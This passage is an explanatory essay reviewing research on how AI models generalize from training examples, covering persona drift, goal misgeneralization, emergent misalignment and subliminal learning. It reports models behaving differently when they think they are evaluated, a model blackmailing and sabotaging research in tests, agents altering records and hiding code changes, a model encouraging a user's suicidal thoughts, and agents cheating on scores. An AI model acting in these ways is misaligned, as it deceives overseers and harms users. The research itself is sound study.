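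|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model was not far from guessing, and the rise from 45% to 51% could mean only that the added documents made its choices slightly closer to random. The rise didn't appear on the textbook questions at all. The fall to 9% is much more convincing, especially because it carried over to questions with no matching documents. Training on good examples also worked better than training on hardly any text about AI. Tice and colleagues point out that the AI in their documents often considers the bad option and rejects it. Such examples would be rare in the other model's training data.

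All four models then received the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly on 34% of the article questions, and the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did so on 9%. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one. Timing mattered less than the comparison with infancy might suggest. Without that instruction, a post-trained model chose badly 13.2% of the time when the documents about well-behaved AI were added throughout pretraining, and 15.2% when about a tenth as many were added in a short stage at the end. The extra documents lowered scores on general tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

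These results show that reading can change what a model predicts an AI assistant will choose. Picking one of two written options is very different from acting on a choice over days of work, which models this small can't do. The researchers trained each version only once, and didn't use the longer reinforcement training that leading companies now add. The good documents also didn't stop later training on narrowly harmful examples from making a model behave badly in other situations.

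### How firmly the character holds

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked inside three openly available models with between 27 and 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five different instructions for each role, which gives 1,200 answers per role. While a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these for each role and for the model's ordinary manner, and defined

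Assistant Axis = average activations as the Assistant − average activations in the other roles.

A reply's position along this axis measures how closely the model is behaving as it usually does. In all three models, the axis lay close to the main direction in which the roles differed, with reviewers and consultants near the Assistant and bards and ghosts far from it. Nearly the same directions appeared in a version of one model from before post-training. So the Assistant seems to have a place among characters the model had already learned from text.

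When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations away from the Assistant end, the models more readily took on other identities, and a harder push often made them speak in a mystical or theatrical style. In ordinary conversation, coding and practical questions kept the models in character, but emotionally vulnerable users and questions about the model's own workings tended to draw them out of it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 drifted further with each exchange and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

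The researchers reduced such behaviour by limiting how far the activations could move. If, to use invented numbers, ordinary replies never fall below 5 on the axis and a new one falls to 2, the method adds 3 in the direction of the Assistant and changes nothing else. The limit made harmful replies less common without making the models less capable. The researchers concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its character.

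The experiment's results can be explained without a hidden actress. An imitator that had followed the conversation into a different kind of scene would likely drift in this way, though the drift doesn't prove that this is what happened. It also qualifies the reassurance Pope drew from GPT-4's fixed parameters, because these models changed character within a conversation while their parameters stayed the same. Their developers could at least read what the models wrote. Newer and larger models may keep their character better, and people also say things under emotional strain that they wouldn't say at work.

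### Disposition or imitation?

Simplicia insists that any mismatch between the character and the machine must show up in behaviour under some conditions. One such condition may be whether the machine thinks it is being watched. Marks and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained on documents stating that it adds certain notes to its computer code only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that someone was evaluating it. That habit is harmless, but kindness could depend on evaluation in the same way. A stable disposition should produce the same choices when the model believes it is in real use. It should also survive further training on unrelated work and hold in different contexts, so that a model that refuses a plain request to deceive a customer still refuses after fifty exchanges of gloomy role-play.

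Doomimir would object that such tests can't catch a con man, who pays back $5 because he hopes to borrow more. The objection is serious if the machine plans ahead and cares what happens after the test. Each test a pure imitator passes is better evidence about similar situations, because it isn't saving its bad behaviour for a better opportunity.

The difference between a disposition and an imitation matters for safety only if they would lead to different behaviour in some situation the machine meets. Nobody can test every situation, and the two give different reasons to expect good behaviour in the untested ones. Suppose a model stays in character in all of 3,000 independent test conversations. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1 in 1,000. The tests therefore can't rule out a rate slightly below that, which would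 mean nearly a thousand failures a day at a million conversations a day. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble the later ones, but a person in real distress may write very differently from a simulated user.

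## Training on good examples: why examples do not fix behaviour in new cases

When a model gives a distressed user a harmful reply, its developers can write a better one and add it to the training examples. Some people propose relying on such examples alone, because they expect a model shown enough good behaviour to behave well.

People learn much of their own ethics from examples. Medical students discuss particular patients, judges compare a dispute with earlier ones, and few of them could give a definition of "good" that fits every verdict they accept. The proposal avoids the problem with the First Law because nobody has to define "harm". Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that for complex problems people mostly can't write down the solution they have in mind, so a machine has to estimate it from examples. Nobody wrote a good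 definition of a cat in terms of pixels, but networks trained on labelled photographs recognize cats well. Systems that learn have also overtaken hand-written ones in translation, speech recognition and Go.

In 1982, the British statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine could learn ethics from "a large number of examples of human behaviour that other people called ethical", together with discussions of ethics. The machine would use these to form general theories detailed enough to cover most realistic situations. Muehlhauser and Helm quote his plan and name four later attempts at something similar. Bruce McLaren's program looked up old rulings by an engineers' ethics board that resembled a new case. Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network to classify short descriptions of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki wanted to use the web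 to find out how most people feel about an act, and Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee worked on software agents that learn from ethical cases.

Susan Anderson, who criticized Asimov's laws, also helped to build a robot that learned from examples. According to the magazine Discover, she and Michael Anderson deployed the toddler-sized robot in 2010 to remind elderly people at home to take their medicine. It has to weigh a patient's health against her right to decide for herself. Ethicists supplied examples of good behaviour, and the robot's computer derived a general principle from them. This is a favourable case for the proposal because the robot has one task and few considerations to weigh, so a small number of examples can cover much of what it will encounter.

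### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a clinic wants a machine to decide whether to send out a patient's medical record, and trains it on four examples:

| Who asks for the record | Has the patient agreed? | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Her family doctor | Yes | Send |
| A surgeon | Yes | Send |
| Her employer | No | Refuse |
| A journalist | No | Refuse |

The clinic wants the machine to learn a consent rule, "send the record if the patient has agreed", but a doctor rule, "send the record if a doctor asks for it", also fits all four examples. Suppose the patient's ex-husband, who is a doctor, asks for her record, and she has said no. A machine that learned the consent rule refuses, but one that learned the doctor rule sends him the record. The second machine made no mistakes in training, so nobody could have detected the problem from its answers. A finite set of examples fits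 many rules that disagree about new cases, a problem called underdetermination.

The clinic can add an example in which a doctor asks and the patient has refused. That eliminates the doctor rule, but if all the examples come from weekdays, it does not eliminate a rule that follows consent on weekdays and sends everything at weekends. Suppose five yes-or-no facts describe each request, giving 2⁵ = 32 kinds of request, and the examples cover 20 of them. A rule could send or withhold the record for each of the other 12, so 2¹² = 4,096 different rules fit every example. For any one of those 12 kinds, half of the rules send the record and half withhold it.

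The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem famous in 1955 with the invented word "grue". With 2031 as the cutoff date, something is grue if it is green and first examined before 2031, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so both descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but they lead to different predictions about the colour of the first new emerald examined in 2031.

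Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to mention a date to define "green", and would find our word the odd one. Choosing the simplest rule therefore helps only after something has settled which rules count as simple. A machine's design and training settle that, and may not settle it as people would.

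David Wolpert proved a related result in the 1990s. His no-free-lunch theorems show that, averaged over every possible rule, no learner does better than random guessing on unseen cases. In the clinic example, if all 4,096 rules are equally likely to be the right one, any answer to a new kind of request has a 50% chance of being right, whatever method produced it.

The theorems leave room for learning from examples to work. Nobody believes that all 4,096 rules are equally likely, since most of them give patternless answers in the 12 open cases, which no clinic would want. Real learners favour some rules over others, a tendency that researchers call inductive bias, and the favoured rules are often the useful ones. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to the network's structure, its training data, the score that training improves, and the procedure that improves it. The common procedures tend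 towards simple functions, for example. The theorems establish that success in new cases depends not only on the examples but also on how well the learner's bias matches what people want.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, brothers and critics of AI, drew a stronger conclusion in 1992. They observed that a puzzle asking for the next number in a sequence always has several possible answers. The sequence 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8, if each number is double the last, or with 7, if the steps grow by one. People mostly agree on what is reasonable, and the brothers thought a network would need the brain's size and structure, and a human upbringing, to agree with us. This was too pessimistic, since image-recognition networks sort most ordinary photographs as people do without such an upbringing.

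### The tanks and the weather

Muehlhauser and Helm object that a machine may learn the wrong ethical principle if its training cases and the cases people use to check it share a coincidence. They illustrate this with a story from the Dreyfus brothers. The army trained a network to tell photographs of a forest with tanks from photographs of the same forest without them. The network did well, even on pictures it had not seen, but it failed on a new batch. Eventually someone noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

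The tank story probably never happened. Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI and statistics, collected many versions of it in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. In some, the tanks are American and Russian, and in others half of them are plywood. The network may pick up on clouds, the time of day, or how the film was developed. One person remembered hearing the story in 1984 about pigeons. No version leads back to a first-hand report. Jeff Kaufman searched separately in *Detecting Tanks* and thought he might have found the original study, but then he found that the Dreyfuses' 1992 article ruled it out. That article calls the story a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus left out that word when he retold the story in a book the same year.

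Branwen thinks the story grew from a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. Fredkin recalled going to a talk in the 1960s about a network that detected tanks, and suggesting from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have confirmed his suspicion. The talk may have been about a project by Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall, which went well enough for the army to classify the results. Their method seems to have removed differences in overall brightness before the pictures were fed to the network.

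There are true stories to put in its place. The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich wanted a program to recognize 54 kinds of insect. His students photographed the specimens in alcohol, one kind at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The program did surprisingly well, until a check of which parts of each picture it used showed that it was relying on the bubbles instead of the insects. In a competition to identify fish, programs could predict the species from the boat on which the photograph was taken. There is also a true story about tanks from the Second World War, when the Soviet army trained dogs to attack tanks, using its own vehicles for practice. In battle the dogs sought out Soviet tanks instead of German ones, perhaps because of the smell of the fuel.

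Branwen accepts that such failures occur but thinks the legend exaggerates them. Researchers now brighten, darken, crop and flip their training pictures so that a network can't rely on such details. Branwen cites a test in which a program that had learned to recognize cars from one collection of photographs scored 57% on that collection and 36% on another, a large drop, though the program had clearly learned something about cars. He also argues that the problem tends to correct itself, since each failure in use provides a new example to train on. That is reassuring when failures do little harm, but less so when the first one does serious harm or nobody notices it.

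### Shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a "shortcut" if it does well on ordinary tests but fails when conditions change. They trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). People go by shape, but the network went by position, and it did no better than guessing once the researchers moved the objects. Another common type of network, built so that position matters much less, could not have taken this shortcut even with the same examples, so the difference would have come entirely from the networks' built-in biases.

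A more serious case involved a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays. It did well at the hospitals that had supplied its training scans, but surprisingly badly on scans from elsewhere. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token that staff placed in the picture. Suppose that 40 in every 100 scans from one hospital show pneumonia, and only 1 in 100 from another. A program could then guess fairly well whether a scan shows pneumonia from the hospital alone.

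The usual test can't catch this. Researchers train the network on a random part of their data and measure how well it does on the rest. Because the split is random, any coincidence in one part will also be in the other. The metal token only stops helping after a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use. Collecting more of the same kind of data doesn't help much either, because, as Geirhos and colleagues put it, "data cannot replace making assumptions". Cows usually stand on grass, so a million more photographs of cows will mostly show more grass, and a network that relies on it may still miss a cow on a beach.

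The X-ray network had no goals. It only turned a picture into a probability. The objection applies to any learner that fits its examples. It doesn't depend on training being a kind of maximizer, though one could call it that because it searches for the settings with the fewest errors. A learner that picked at random from all the rules that fit would be just as likely to end up with a bad one, and probably more so.

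### Same training, different machines

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that training can go wrong even when the examples contain no misleading coincidences. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on the usual test. Which model it produces may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that set a network's starting state.

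Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for *D* days on average. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch it, the number of infections grows at the rate

β − 1/*D*.

This difference can be worked out from the early figures, but β and *D* cannot be worked out separately. With invented numbers, β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 give 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per day, and β = 0.7 and *D* = 2 also give 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The two curves match at first but later separate, because each infected person would initially infect β × *D* others, which is 3 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. In the model, about 30% of the population is ill at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 4.5% at the peak of the second. A learner with perfect data on the early weeks and exactly the right kind of model could still be wrong about the peak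 by a factor of more than six. It would be helped by finding out how long patients stay infectious, but not by more early data.

D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 image-recognition networks identically except for the random numbers. They also tested 30 larger networks that shared earlier training on about 300 million images and differed only in the final stage. The standard test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A harder test, ObjectNet, shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

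| | 50 ordinary networks | 30 larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| How often two networks disagree, ImageNet | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| The same, for the kinds of object in ObjectNet | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| How often two networks disagree, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

The results on damaged pictures are better evidence than the disagreement on ObjectNet, because two networks that are wrong three quarters of the time will often be wrong in different ways simply because the pictures are hard. On very blocky versions of the ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of the 50 networks had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.1 on the clean photographs. A network's accuracy on the clean photographs was a poor guide to its accuracy on the blocky ones, so someone choosing among the 50 by the usual test would in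 effect be choosing at random.

The same thing happened with networks that screen photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. Ten of them differed only in the random start of their final training. They performed similarly on photographs from the types of camera used in training, but varied more on photographs from a new type. D'Amour and colleagues found that language models varied in a similar way in how much they relied on gender stereotypes.

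A developer can make use of this variation by training several copies and sending a case to a person whenever they disagree. In the clinic, one copy might have learned the consent rule and another the doctor rule, so they would disagree about the ex-husband's request. But copies that all learned the same shortcut will agree on the same wrong answer, as ten networks that all read the metal token would. To catch those errors, somebody has to think of the right test, such as scans from a new hospital. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for each behaviour that matters, and they are hopeful that training can favour better rules without making a model worse at its ordinary work.

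### How small errors add up

New cases can come from outside, as with the new camera or the new hospital, but a machine that acts also creates them itself. Suppose it learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver who keeps to the middle of her lane. The recordings contain hardly any views from the edge of the road. If the machine steers slightly wrong, it moves towards the edge, where it has few examples to go by and is more likely to make another mistake.

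Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Take a task with *T* steps, in which each wrong step costs 1. Suppose that in the situations the expert gets into, the learner departs from what she would do with probability ε at each step. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the expected cost would be *T*ε. But after its first mistake the learner may be somewhere the expert never went, and its error rate there could be anything. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step *t* then costs *T* − *t* + 1, and its probability is at most ε. Adding up over all the steps, the expected cost is at most

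ε × [*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1] = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, this is 0.001 × 5,050 = 5.05, while *T*ε is only 0.1. The total can be nearly twice as large if ε is just an average over the steps, because all the errors might then fall on the first step. The chance of an error there would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and it could ruin all 100 steps, for an expected 0.1 × 100 = 10 ruined steps. This is Ross and Bagnell's bound, *T*²ε. Doubling the task's length doubles *T*ε but quadruples *T*²ε.

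The learner in this derivation has no goal beyond copying the expert as well as it can. The cost is used only to evaluate the learner and doesn't affect its behaviour. So the bound applies to a pure imitator, the kind of machine that seems safest once the maximizer is removed. A chatbot is in a similar position because each reply becomes part of its next input, which may be one reason models drift out of character in long conversations.

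The bound describes the worst case, and in many tasks mistakes do less damage. If the machine always gets back on course within five steps, each mistake adds at most 5 to the total, which is then at most 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. That may be realistic on a wide, empty road, but it is less realistic for a machine that signs contracts, where one wrong signature can change everything that follows.

Developers can also teach a machine to recover from mistakes. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a network to steer a van by imitating a human driver. He shifted the camera pictures sideways, so that the van seemed to have strayed, and paired each one with the steering that would bring it back. This worked because he could calculate the right steering from geometry.

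Where no formula supplies it, the usual remedy is to ask the expert. Ross and Bagnell's own methods train the learner over several rounds of interaction. In a popular later method, the learner attempts the task and the developers record the situations it gets into. The expert marks what she would have done in each, and the developers add these corrections to the examples, train again, and repeat. Now ε measures the learner's errors in the situations it reaches itself, which are the ones that matter. If the expert could always repair a mistake at an extra cost of at most *u*, the expected extra cost is roughly *u* × *T*ε, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task. But if some mistakes can't be repaired, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is again *T*²ε.

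People who use this method have to let a half-trained machine make its mistakes somewhere, either in a good simulator or in a place where mistakes do little damage, and the expert has to be available round after round. Muehlhauser and Helm worry that a superintelligent machine would create circumstances for which no examples could have prepared it. But an ordinary imitator can also end up in situations that no competent person would have got into, and the expert has to know what to do there. A driving instructor knows how to get a car off the verge, but a hospital's ethics committee would find it much harder to decide what a machine should do after it has promised the same kidney to two patients.

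## How trained models have generalized from examples

Examples like the clinic's leave open which rule a machine learns. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that people's choices between two answers also leave this open, because somebody may prefer an answer for several unrelated reasons. The case for training on good examples therefore depends on which rules models tend to learn in practice.

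Trained models have often generalized from examples the way people hoped. In 2021, researchers at Google trained a language model called FLAN to follow written instructions for dozens of tasks, and it got better at kinds of tasks they had held back from training. OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned to follow instructions from examples that were over 96% English. It could then follow some instructions in other languages, although it sometimes replied in English. Nearly all of its examples fitted the rule "follow instructions only if they are in English" as well as they fitted the rule "follow instructions in any language".

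### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known failure comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a score for the results. The agents got 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still got past the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

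This is called goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but its goal did not. An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal may do far more damage than one that forgets how to jump, which can only cause accidents. Despite the word "goal", the problem isn't limited to maximizers. The park clerk, playing by the rule "keep right and avoid the enemies", would miss the coin too.

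Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in which varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. An agent trained in a maze needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues always put a piece of cheese in the top right corner, and their agent learned to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

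In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Both choices fit the training, so whether that was a mistake depends on what the researchers wanted.

### Bad advice about cars

The people who trained these agents knew which coincidence to break, but language models may generalize from a connection that nobody has thought of. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a fairly small set of examples, using 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security holes. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named "emergent misalignment".

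Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Models fine-tuned on the correct answers did not become misaligned. When a user needed money quickly, a model fine-tuned on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, though part of the difference may come from how the researchers counted absurd replies.

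The effect also occurs outside OpenAI's models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Most of this training data was deliberately bad, and more realistic data had milder effects. When Wang and colleagues trained models on natural, human-written data, the models became broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or if the original model was already slightly misaligned. A model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks didn't become broadly malicious, but it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. It also took only 200 harmless examples to restore a model trained on insecure code. But someone has to notice the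 damage first, and tests limited to code would have missed the model's advice to rob a bank.

### Which pattern training strengthens

The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from human text, and further training strengthens whichever broad pattern most simply accounts for the new examples. A model trained on bad advice about cars could learn to be wrong about cars or to write as a character who means people harm, since both fit the examples. On this account, a malicious character is a simple pattern for the model because human text contains so many of them.

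We can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose the model starts with a weight of 0.989 on "careful adviser", 0.01 on "malicious adviser" and 0.001 on "careful except about cars". A careful adviser gives bad advice about a car with probability 0.01, and each of the others does so with probability 0.5. After three pieces of bad advice, the weights are in the proportions

0.989 × 0.01³ : 0.01 × 0.5³ : 0.001 × 0.5³.

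That gives the careful adviser a probability of less than 0.1%, the malicious one about 91%, and the one who is only bad about cars about 9%. After another thousand bad answers about cars, the ratio between the last two would still be about ten to one, because both predict those answers equally well. A few examples of good medical advice would reverse the ratio. A network doesn't keep a table of characters, but training may favour some patterns over others in a similar way.

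There is good evidence that models have such patterns and that training can strengthen them. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the bad training, using a tool that splits it into about 2.1 million features. The feature with the strongest effect on misbehaviour corresponded to a "toxic persona". Artificially strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and suppressing it improved the misaligned ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did much the same with four openly available models and raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. They traced the features to web documents about villains and domination.

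Wang and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning, using a grader that scored bad advice higher, and these models became broadly misaligned too. A score contains much less information than a written answer, so the models probably had the pattern already, and training only had to select it.

If the explanation is right, training on the same answers should do less harm when something other than bad character accounts for them. Betley and colleagues tested this by changing the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear. Some developers now apply this idea in a method called inoculation prompting. They instruct a model to misbehave during training, which makes it less likely to misbehave later without the instruction.

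The claim that training picks the simplest pattern has less support. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the bad examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong case of one, which suggests that such a model is hard to reach, though a wider search might still find it. A wholesale change of character also can't fully explain the misbehavior, because its severity varies between questions. In all twelve settings that *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examined, a question tended to get a more malicious answer the more closely the original model's internal activity on it resembled its activity on the training examples.

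### Good examples spread too

If a few thousand wrong answers about cars can select a bad character, good examples should be able to select a good one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement training with conversations in which it was rewarded for fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible steps. A comparison model used the same amount of computing on ordinary training alone. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 tests built independently of these conversations. It scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average and did significantly worse on only three tests.

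When the new conversations covered only health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests about other matters. For example, it scored 0.400 for not cheating on impossible programming tasks, compared with 0.136 for the ordinary model. When the conversations instead excluded health and science, results on health tests still improved.

One control experiment kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This produced no significant improvement on ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the traits had improved seven of them. A developer who knew only which situations a model practised on could therefore predict little about how it will turn out.

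The improved model also refused more often, in 23.9% of answers on the alignment tests compared with 13.2%, and in 2.7% of everyday chats compared with 1.5%. Refusals don't explain the result, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that neither model refused. A bigger limitation is that the health training was narrow only in its subject. It rewarded honesty and caution, which are much of what the other tests measure, so the model had to apply these traits to new subjects but didn't have to infer from medical answers alone that honesty was the goal.

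Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) used narrower examples in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They trained a small model only to be helpful, then trained it on 1,000 more examples. Half were ordinary help, and half were good responses to a single kind of harmful request, which was harassment in one version and illegal acts in the other. Both versions became safer in general, even on kinds of request that the researchers had filtered out of the training data, such as requests for help with weapons in the harassment version.

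A general habit of refusing could produce much of that improvement, but it wouldn't explain why the models also picked up moral opinions. The researchers had based the good responses on one of four constitutions, which emphasized consequences, duty, virtue or subordination to humans. A model trained on the consequentialist responses, for instance, agreed more with consequentialist statements than with ones about duty. The constitutions that produced the safest models after broad training did not always do so after narrow training. A developer who chose a constitution by the usual tests could therefore choose badly for new situations.

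*Emergent Alignment* (Kolář, 2026), a preprint with almost the same name, investigates a different question. It trained a model on the kind of bad code that normally causes emergent misalignment, rather than on narrow good examples. The model also regularly checked its own answers for ethical problems, and further training steered it away from the answers it judged bad. The check used a version of Asimov's laws, although asking "what would Jesus do?" worked about as well. The model's average alignment score was 91 with the checks and 85 without them.

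The experiment used a single model with four billion parameters, and another model scored its answers. Kolář notes that this judge gave 85 or 90 to answers it disagreed with, even when people would have found nothing misaligned in them, so it is hard to say what a gap of six points means. If the result holds up, it shows that a model can resist the side effects of bad examples while still recognizing a bad answer, but not that good behaviour spreads by itself.

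### Showing and explaining

Examples of good behavior can show a model only what to do, or they can also explain why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at Anthropic after Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in the company's tests. The researchers worked mainly with a related model, Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often it resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime in invented situations. The table gives the size of each training set in tokens (words or parts of words).

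| Training examples | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional examples | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in situations much like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

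About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations almost the same as those in the tests made surprisingly little difference. To get answers with more reasoning, the researchers gave the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty, and removed these instructions before training. In the advice examples, the user, not the AI, faces the temptation. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI discusses what to do. These examples worked as well as a set 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests.

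The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the answers probably improved in other ways too. Most of the benefit of the advice examples came from a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. Good stories may also help, even if they contain little argument. Training on documents about the constitution together with stories about admirable AIs reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

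Training examples that resembled the tests lowered the failure rate on those tests, but not on broader audits that Kutasov and colleagues had kept separate. Anyone who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved. In a follow-up, Anthropic searched more widely through simulated workplaces and still found cases of AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

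### Repairs that held up on new tests

A fix is more convincing if it also works on a test that wasn't used to develop it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten familiar faults out of small models. The faults included deception, telling users what they want to hear, and making claims that a source doesn't support. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

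The score came from three to five tests of the same fault. For each test, it measured how much of the distance to a perfect result the method had covered:

*c* = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score).

An improvement from 0.4 to 0.7 gives *c* = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these values, the *n*th root of the product of *n* values. A method that scores 0.8 on two tests and 0 on a third has an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0, so a trick that works on only some of the tests scores 0 overall.

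For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's result on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further study also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced the fault in nearly all the simulated conversations used as a final check. But when agents trained against only one test, the gains did not carry over to other tests. Varying the tests seems to have helped much as varying the coin's position did in CoinRun.

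The agents' best methods also beat proposals from 28 human safety researchers, but the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the repairs would survive extensive later training on other work. The approach also works only on faults that somebody has already noticed and can measure, so it could not have been used on emergent misalignment before Betley and colleagues discovered it.

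### Numbers that taught a model to like cats

Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can also spread through examples in which no reader would notice it, whereas a careful reader could have seen that the code was insecure and the car advice wrong. They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out any reply that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. The student was then more likely than before to name the cat as its favourite animal, an effect they called subliminal learning. It didn't work when teacher and student came from different original models, so the numbers did not encode the trait in a form that would work on every model.

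In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Suppose one layer of a model is a 4,096 × 4,096 table, which holds about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA correction of rank 8 multiplies a 4,096 × 8 table by an 8 × 4,096 table, so it has only 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers to adjust. With so few, the student may be unable to match the teacher's lists without also picking up its animal preference. The effect was weak when the rank was very low or very high, and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model.

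How often a model showed its teacher's preference also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. A model that learned from a teacher that favored wolves mentioned them in up to 50.4% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training. With no instructions, the figure was 12.9%, not far above its 8.9% before training.

Subliminal learning is therefore less alarming than it first seemed, though Cloud and colleagues also found it in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, whose training method is not public. It is still the clearest case in which nobody could have predicted the effect of training examples by reading them.

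### Can anyone predict the result?

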